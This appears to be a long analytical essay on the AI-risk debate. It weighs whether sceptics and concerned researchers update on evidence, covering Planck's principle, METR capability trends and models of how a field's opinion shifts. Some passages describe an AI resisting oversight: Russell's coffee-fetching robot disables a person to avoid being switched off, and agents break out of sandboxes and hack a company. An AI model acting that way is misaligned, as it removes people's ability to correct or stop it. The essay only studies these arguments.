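The bet tested a disagreement between two people concerned about AI risk, so it cannot count against the sceptics. It is more useful as an example of how to make one's views accountable. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, which doubles the odds, and his probability of a very abrupt transition from 30 to 50 per cent, which multiplies the odds by 2.3.

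Brooks has kept the longest record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up well but were overall "a little too optimistic". In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he settled seven more before their dates, leaving 19 open.

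Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast fails only if the event comes too soon, and it succeeds if the event never happens. This makes it a suitable test for the AI risk dispute, in which concerned people accuse sceptics of underestimating the speed of progress. But of the 14 entries in his table for robotics and AI, six describe robots and six describe what researchers, journalists or investors will be saying. Only two are about what software can do, and one, an AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse, is not due before 2030. The record is good evidence that Brooks can judge how slowly machines move into the physical world, but it provides little evidence about his judgement of AI that works through a computer, which has improved much faster.

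The other software entry was a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context, which Brooks expected to be in use by 2025. He marked this prediction as too optimistic, because language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. Some chatbots were keeping notes between conversations by then, and another judge might have accepted them as meeting the prediction. Brooks is the only judge of his predictions, but he doesn't always rule in his own favour. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large American cities before 2028, and he now counts taxis with remote human helpers, which makes the forecast easier to refute.

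He grades himself more generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that the key paper already existed. He counts this as a success because language models became famous in that period and grew out of a 2017 paper, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But he explains in the same scorecard that language models are built from many-layered neural networks, which is what deep learning means. He got the date right, but he had predicted a replacement for deep learning, and language models are an extension of it.

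LeCun's record also divides between language and the physical world. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he later considered the excitement over ChatGPT and similar models a misdirected fad that would soon hit a dead end. Since then, a language model has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could have done by replaying existing knowledge. LeCun had made his exception for mathematics five weeks before the proof.

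LeCun's claims about AI's limits in the physical world have held up better. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records him pointing out in March 2024 that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once. No robot learns that fast, and Brooks reported in 2026 that he had still seen no demonstration of a robot coping with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home. This supports LeCun's view that language models lack something people have, but it doesn't show that an AI needs the missing ability to be dangerous.

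### Forecasts of catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe multiplies two probabilities, the chance that AI far more capable than people arrives by some date and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Progress in AI is strong evidence about the first and weak evidence about the second.

Suppose two people put a at 20 per cent, but one puts b at 50 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. Their estimates of the risk are 10 per cent and 0.2 per cent. If new AI systems persuade both of them to raise a to 80 per cent, the estimates become 40 per cent and 0.8 per cent. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, and the second person still thinks the risk is tiny. So rapid progress should raise sceptics' estimates a lot if they relied on AI being far off, and hardly at all if they think it will be easy to control. Ng's comparison with Mars relied on the first argument, as did most of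 Brooks's 2014 essay. LeCun used both.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence either way. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent a year for the past ten years would have given a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe in that time. The likelihood ratio favouring no risk over that person's view is therefore only 1.1. Many concerned people also expected no danger until AI became much more capable, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence for or against their view.

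The argument about b was already under way in October 2019, when LeCun, Russell and others debated it on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange, which began with "Don't fear the Terminator", an article LeCun co-wrote. Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, an argument reproduced by Parlons Futur. The reward is 1, and p is the chance that a nearby person switches the robot off first. The robot expects a reward of 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them, so it will disable them if it can, for any p above 0. It needs neither hatred nor a survival instinct to do this, so Brooks's argument that machines are nowhere near malevolence misses the main worry.

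LeCun answered that nobody would build such a robot. With a penalty c for harming people, the robot expects 1 − c from disabling the person, so it leaves the person alone whenever c is greater than p. He wrote that Russell's problem would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Russell usually replies to such answers that a capable machine will find harms its designers forgot to penalise, as companies find gaps in tax law. Which of them is right depends on how completely people can list what they care about, and how careful they will be when they are in a hurry.

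The Hugging Face incident is relevant to the second of these. In 2016 LeCun thought disaster would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes. Ten years later he described badly designed sandboxes at leading AI companies and said that many of these companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. By his own account, competent people do make some of the mistakes he thought disaster would require. His reply that the incidents were preventable is probably true, but his argument depends on people preventing them reliably. He can still say that these were minor failures by systems too weak to threaten anyone, and that engineers will learn from them as aircraft designers did.

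In December 2023, Ng described an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause most of them. Across many attempts, GPT-4 never used the function. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-4, but it does little to show which side is right, because most people concerned about AI risk worry about much more capable systems and would have expected the same result. Sceptics can fairly make the same objection to anyone who treats the Hugging Face incident as a preview of extinction.

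### The three checks applied to all six

Bostrom and Russell fairly easily meet the test of having moved as far as the evidence they accept implies, because neither had based his argument on AI coming soon. Russell wrote in 2019 that his own guess for superhuman AI, about eighty years, was more cautious than most researchers'. His later support for a ban is what one would expect if he has since come to think superhuman AI could arrive much sooner. Bostrom has changed his advice more than his view of the danger.

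Yudkowsky is a harder case. In 2008 he argued, against the economist Robin Hanson, that a single project might suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Since then several companies have stayed close together while spending enormous sums on steady improvements, which looks more like what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky is no less worried. He can argue that the sudden jump will come only once AI does most AI research, so both sides should expect years of steady progress first. That defence is consistent, but it means nothing seen so far could have counted against him on this point.

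Of the sceptics' arguments, Ng's claim that artificial general intelligence is as remote as overpopulation on Mars has weakened most, since he now writes tests for it. His other reasons, including that people will be able to steer AI as it develops, have not weakened in the same way. Brooks accepts that coding assistants have made real progress but sees little in robotics, where his 2014 essay placed the obstacles. By his own argument he has little to revise, unless an AI can do great harm without being able to handle physical objects. LeCun has made an exception for mathematics and software, which matter a great deal to the development of AI, but has drawn no conclusion about risk from this.

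Brooks did the best job of saying in advance what would change his mind about AI capabilities. Yudkowsky also did this with the Olympiad, and he named several later events that would favour Christiano's picture over his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe. But someone who expects sudden disaster has few chances to be proved wrong beforehand. Christiano reported that the two of them could not find a clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days" in which Yudkowsky thought something very unlikely.

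In 2019 LeCun came close to naming a condition for taking the debate seriously. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opens with his remark that until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous systems with real intelligence, the debate was about "the sex of angels". Agents that break out of a sandbox and hack a company look like at least a hint. But LeCun can reply that language models are the wrong design, and his condition was too vague for anyone to show that he is dodging it. Ng's office-work test is much more precise, but he has not said that an AI passing it would make him worry about extinction. Russell signed a statement that gives conditions for lifting the ban it asks for, but it is hard to tell when one of them, scientific agreement, has been met. Bostrom's 1998 forecast comes due in about 2033 and concerns only capability.

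In his 2014 essay, Brooks did not hold early and late forecasts of AI to the same standard. He cited a study of 95 past predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that nobody knows when it will come. Yet he also wrote that malevolent AI would most likely take centuries, although his conclusion applies to late dates as well as early ones. Some of his critics also treated the other side unfairly. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credits him with dispelling common myths about the state of AI, and complains that each side was stereotyping the other, with researchers cast as mad scientists and Bostrom as a frightened technophobe.

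LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement that directs money to causes it thinks will do the most good, including reducing AI risk. Ng has made a similar charge against technology companies. But if having an interest in a view counts against it, this would also apply to Ng, who invests in AI start-ups, to LeCun, whose company is developing an alternative to language models, and to Yudkowsky, whose institute and book depend on people taking the danger seriously. The consistent approach is to set everyone's interests aside and look at the arguments.

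Yudkowsky presents the Riemann proof as a warning sign that people had named beforehand. If so, each year without a proof should have been slightly reassuring, by an amount that depends on how likely he thought a proof was. He gave no such probability in the statement. Russell demands proof that safeguards will work, but his coffee robot argument holds only for a machine that maximises one fixed reward, and whether real systems will behave like that is also an open question. Bostrom does relatively well here because he weighs the deaths that delay would cause against the risk of going ahead in his 2026 paper.

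According to *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a review of the 2019 exchange on the Alignment Forum, probably none of the participants significantly changed their minds. That would be unsurprising, since they had mostly heard each other's arguments before.

### Late changes of mind and early persistence

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, are the clearest counterexamples to the claim that older scientists don't change their minds. Both became publicly alarmed in 2023, Hinton at 75 and Bengio at 59. Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. He said he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had been struck by how much language models could do, and by the ability of thousands of digital copies to learn different things and share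 them at once. Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and told the US Senate that what researchers had thought was decades or even centuries away might now be a few years or decades off. Both cited evidence of AI's capabilities as a reason for their change of view, and both had a good deal to lose by it, since the danger came from research they had done. Bengio's change was not sudden, as he had already taken the problem seriously enough to moderate the 2019 debate. Two famous cases can't show how common such changes are, any more than Jeans's could for quantum theory, but they do show that scientists with long careers and large reputations can change their minds.

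All three prize-winners had earlier refused to change their minds about neural networks, and were right. The first mathematical models of neurons date from 1943, but neural networks did not become the main method for labelling images until 2012. Brooks writes that people declared the idea dead many times, while "a few brave, or stubborn, souls persisted". LeCun developed one of the most important kinds of network at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, and Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* describes the years that followed as deep learning's time in the "intellectual wilderness".

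That experience gives each of them a modest reason to trust their own judgement when most colleagues disagree. Researchers who persisted just as bravely with ideas that failed did not win the Turing Award, so the winners are a selected group, like the theories in the historical studies. Their earlier success also concerned a technical question that experiments could settle. It cannot favour either side of the AI risk dispute, because Hinton and Bengio are on one side and LeCun is on the other.

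LeCun's case shows that a persistent researcher can be right about one thing and wrong about another. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he recalls advocating self-supervised learning, in which a system trains by predicting hidden parts of its data, for many years before it became central to language models. He had been working mainly on video because he thought a system that could learn from video could learn anything, but video turned out to be much harder than text.

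## Where the comparison with the AI risk dispute holds and where it fails

By the time Planck wrote his memoir, physicists agreed about heat, so he could name the people who had resisted the truth. Nobody can do that yet for the AI risk dispute. Calling LeCun or Brooks the old guard assumes that the people worried about AI risk will turn out to be right, and calling Yudkowsky the old guard assumes the opposite. In 1970, supporters of polywater, which turned out not to exist, could have quoted Planck as confidently as supporters of continental drift.

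The AI risk dispute may also end differently. Ocean-floor data persuaded geologists of continental drift within a few years, while its opponents were still alive. A catastrophe would settle the AI argument in favor of the people worried about it, but too late for the lesson to be of much use. If none happens, they can credit the precautions or say that the danger still lies ahead.

### Which side is the old guard

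Concern about advanced AI has only recently become a mainstream view, but it builds on an argument that is at least forty years old. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces one foundation of this concern, the idea that accelerating technology will transform human life, to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalised from the growth of coal mining to a law of acceleration for all technology, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published the first statement that such a transformation was inevitable. Neither man's prediction amounts to concern in the sense used here, since many people who expect AI to transform society are cheerful about it.

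Concern about AI risk reached governments suddenly. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards international oversight.

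Which view is established depends on the place and the year. A machine-learning student who worried about extinction in 2005 was probably in the minority in the laboratory, but on an AI company's safety team today, that is more likely to be true of a student who thinks the danger isn't real.

If concern about AI risk were a new idea spreading among the young, students should be more concerned than their elders. The little evidence available suggests the opposite. In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center's sentence, but only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Harvard students differ from voters in much more than age, so this is weak evidence about the effect of youth.

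The roles can also change within one side. Yudkowsky has long feared that developers must make a superintelligent system safe at the first attempt. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that this expectation is waning among alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because companies have improved their models in small steps and can correct mistakes as they go. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can evolve with the models. A young researcher who agrees with Leike might see Yudkowsky much as Sommerfeld's young mathematicians saw Ostwald, though Yudkowsky can still reply that steady progress was to be expected first.

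Planck's principle also explains disagreement by when people learned their subject. But Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Fisher and Severini think this is because much of the disagreement is not technical but depends on untested assumptions about how technology develops over long periods. Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to mood, and called himself "mildly depressed". If he is right, the dispute would not end when one generation retires, because the next will also include both optimists and pessimists.

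### Months against generations

A generation of scientists takes about forty years to turn over. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) found that this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. In that time, fewer than 1 in 100 members leave a field of constant size.

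Critics dispute how much the trend means. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those measured at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and Naam thinks the gap is widening. The models also do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even on this task, the newest models were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier had been clearly below it.

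The rate seems fairly solid for the tasks METR uses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed the estimates of how long people take over each task to be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. Even if practical ability grew five times more slowly than METR's trend, doubling every 18 months, a field of constant size would lose less than 4 per cent of its members per doubling. On any of these estimates, nearly all the people who will have to judge the next few years of evidence are already in the field.

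Expert opinion on timing has also moved quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Turnover among researchers in a single year can't explain that change.

Some forecasters revise their views within weeks. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best system at the end of the year would complete tasks of about 24 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said this already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, took a week to respond to a METR assessment published that November. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly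 towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress would then run away, because a shortage of computing power might still slow it.

All these revisions concern how fast AI is improving. The expected date moved by 13 years, but the median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent. Views about danger may change more slowly because they depend less on anything METR can measure.

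People can change their views about danger in an evening, at least when they are new to the subject. At the Harvard event, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares gave a short talk and then answered objections and questions. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

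This looks like Planck's pattern, in which newcomers are open to new ideas and experts are not. But the two groups had started with similar estimates, and the experts had presumably heard the arguments before, so they had little reason to change theirs. The newcomers may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running the survey.

### How a field can change without deaths or conversions

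AI research has been growing, and over several years growth alone can shift a field's average opinion a long way. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 members accept a new view, the field grows by 30 per cent a year, and half the newcomers accept the view. If nobody leaves, dies or changes their mind, the share who accept it rises from 10 per cent to about 39 per cent in five years.

| Year | People | Acceptors | Share |
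|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,300 | 250 | 19% |
| 2 | 1,690 | 445 | 26% |
| 3 | 2,197 | 698 | 32% |
| 4 | 2,856 | 1,028 | 36% |
| 5 | 3,713 | 1,456 | 39% |

In general the share after t years is

a = q − (q − a₀) / (1 + g)^t

where a₀ is the share at the start, q is the share among newcomers and g is the yearly growth rate. Here that gives 0.5 − 0.4/3.71, or 39 per cent. All 900 original opponents are still in the field and still opposed. The total number of opponents has more than doubled, so anyone who counted heads instead of shares would think the old view was thriving.

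The share can never pass 50 per cent this way, because only half the newcomers accept the view. A near-consensus like the one on plate tectonics is possible only if opponents convert or nearly all newcomers accept the view. If only 5 per cent of newcomers accepted it, growth would instead lower the share from 10 to about 6 per cent in the same five years.

In the 2023 survey, newcomers held much the same views as long-serving AI researchers, so there is little sign that the field's growth has shifted average opinion.

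Alignment research is a different case, because people mostly join it when they are already concerned. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and found that only about 40 per cent had been involved for two years or more. If nobody had left, the field would be growing by almost 60 per cent a year. The real figure is probably lower, because Berg and colleagues found their respondents through LessWrong, an online forum where newcomers may be overrepresented. As the field grows, surveys of "AI experts" could show rising concern simply because they include more alignment researchers, so comparing two such surveys requires knowing whom each one invited.

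### Late converts and risky views

If Messeri was right that scientists with secure careers are the first to back a risky view, one would expect late-career converts such as Hinton and Bengio. But two famous cases can hardly test the hypothesis.

Suppose 80 per cent of early converts are late in their careers if Messeri is right, but only 20 per cent are if he is wrong, the same as in the field as a whole. Two late-career converts would then give a likelihood ratio of (0.8/0.2)², or 16, in his favour. However, the public hears mainly about famous converts, and famous researchers are mostly old. If a late-career convert is ten times as likely to make the news as a young one, 98 per cent of the converts people hear about will be late in their careers if Messeri is right, and 71 per cent if he is wrong. The likelihood ratio for the two converts then falls to (0.98/0.71)², which is less than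 2.

The timing doesn't clearly fit either. Hinton spoke out in May 2023, the same month that hundreds of researchers signed the Center's statement. If concern was already becoming respectable, the hypothesis predicts that younger researchers should have been moving faster. One could reply that Hinton helped make it respectable, but then the date when speaking out stopped being risky depends on whose account one accepts.

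The earliest modern advocates, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, fit even worse, because both took up the subject in their twenties. The hypothesis can be stretched to include Yudkowsky, who had no academic post to lose, like Darwin's naturalists with private means. But if it covers both a 75-year-old professor and a self-taught man in his twenties, neither case really tests it.

A better test would start with a list of AI researchers chosen before anyone knew their opinions. Researchers on hiring committees could then rate, for each year, how much a public statement of concern about AI risk, or of scepticism, would have hurt a candidate. Messeri had no such ratings, but the AI risk dispute is recent enough for committee members to give them from memory.

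### Who might be keeping others out

In its essay *Science advances one funeral at a time* (2024), AE Studio, a company that does alignment research alongside its other work, made a version of the claim that established interests keep new ideas out. It argued that alignment research attracts talented people who also care about their careers, and who therefore drift towards safe, partly established topics, although most of them doubt that such work will solve the problem in time.

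The evidence comes from a survey by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop of AE Studio. Respondents generally disagreed that alignment research is on track to succeed, and that it covers the range of plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside them. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work.

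Career incentives could produce that pattern, but Berg and colleagues only suspect that they do. People may prefer evaluations because they can tell whether an evaluation worked. The two survey results don't contradict each other, because researchers can doubt that a whole field will succeed and still think their own part of it is the best option available.

AE Studio's title doesn't fit its evidence well, because most of the respondents were under 30. If researchers that young crowd onto safe topics, the deaths of their elders will not help, and the pressure must come from employers and funders or from the researchers' own judgement. The historical examples are also weak. The essay lists eight scientists whom colleagues mocked or ignored, including Wegener, Boltzmann and Marshall, and dates the acceptance of plate tectonics to the 1950s, more than a decade too early. One reader replied that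 many scientists lived to accept Marshall's work on ulcers and Barbara McClintock's on genes that move between chromosomes. Another pointed out that experts also dismiss many exciting ideas that are false.

AE Studio has an interest in the conclusion because it presents its own research as work on "neglected approaches". That is a reason to ask for better evidence, and the same would be true of any established laboratory that claimed the field was well balanced.

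The survey also hints that researchers may drop good ideas that nobody would have objected to, because they overestimate their colleagues' disapproval. Respondents predicted that their colleagues would see alignment research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but most of those colleagues did not. However, respondents accurately guessed how promising their colleagues found particular lines of research, so this kind of misunderstanding would not explain why so few choose theory.

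In November 2022, alignment research had a shock comparable to a star scientist's death when the FTX Future Fund, a large donor, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Researchers could compare topics that relied on the fund with similar topics that did not. If people with different approaches entered the affected topics, that would suggest the fund's preferences had been shaping the work, whereas a fall in all work would suggest the fund had only been paying for it.

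Other data would be easier to collect. An organisation could ask researchers in confidence what they would study if their salary were guaranteed for ten years, then ask the same people again after some of them had won permanent posts. It could also send funders and referees matched proposals that differ only in whether the applicant is concerned or sceptical about AI risk. Both sceptics who believe that safety funders reward alarm and concerned researchers who believe that machine-learning departments punish it should want that experiment.

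AI companies control the evidence, which Planck's opponents never did. Ostwald could not stop anyone from measuring how heat flows. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

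METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but redactions hide most of the evidence behind them. Naam, who thinks popular forecasts run far ahead of reality, calls the redactions irresponsible, and Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is close, also regrets them. The redactions also make it harder to tell whether sceptics are entrenched, because a sceptic whose view changes only slightly after reading METR's conclusions has not ignored the hidden evidence, which outsiders were not allowed to see.

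### From "entrenched" to "wrong"

Planck's principle can be a reason to discount an expert's opinion, but it isn't evidence that the expert is mistaken. People who quote it against an opponent usually mean to suggest that it is. Suppose a sceptical expert would call the risk tiny with probability 90 per cent if it were tiny and 30 per cent if it were serious. The expert's opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a tiny risk. If the expert is so committed that they would call the risk tiny 95 per cent of the time in either case, the ratio is 1, and a listener should leave their odds unchanged.

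A stubborn sceptic's denial of AI risk would be a sign of danger only if the sceptic were more likely to deny the risk when it is serious. Likewise, if a concerned veteran would be alarmed whatever happened, that alarm is no reason to feel reassured.

Entrenchment also doesn't determine whether a person's arguments are sound. Russell's coffee robot argument and LeCun's reply to it can be judged without knowing either man's motives. Yudkowsky made the general point in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a bare assertion about rocks, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But once a speaker has given the full argument and references, the speaker's standing adds very little.

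But most people cannot check the argument. Fisher and Severini cite research showing that the public understands AI poorly and relies on cues from prominent people. Political leaders often defer to experts for the same reason, so both groups often have only testimony to go on. Suppose an outsider finds 90 per cent of the sound arguments in some field convincing, and 80 per cent of the unsound ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, while the word of one unentrenched expert in the example above had a ratio of 3. The blog essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends people who decline to follow clever arguments they can't answer, on the ground that most of us could be talked into many terrible ideas. Whether or not Soares is right, that caution might apply to the newcomers at Harvard, whose views moved most after a single talk.

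So an outsider does have a reason to care who is entrenched, and the accusation should rest on specifics. The critic who examined Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* eventually narrowed the main charge, arguing that it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident that AI would leap ahead suddenly, because the arguments for a leap still had significant gaps. After readers objected to another of the examples, the critic said it needed further caveats or should be removed. A charge that specific can be checked, and it helps an outsider decide which of Yudkowsky's opinions to discount.

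Discounting veterans' opinions for entrenchment changes an outsider's conclusion only if one side is discounted more than the other. If a concerned veteran's opinion and a sceptical veteran's opinion each have a likelihood ratio of 3, in opposite directions, they cancel out. If both veterans are completely entrenched, each ratio is 1, and the outsider ends up in the same place. Planck's principle therefore favours one side only if the other side's veterans are more entrenched, and the public records of six famous people are not enough to show that.

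An outsider can also look for people who could easily have taken the other side. Hinton, a convert, is one example, since his earlier view shows that he was not bound to be alarmed, though each side will put forward its own converts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This would help with bias from money and loyalty, but not from temperament, which Hinton considers the source of the disagreement.
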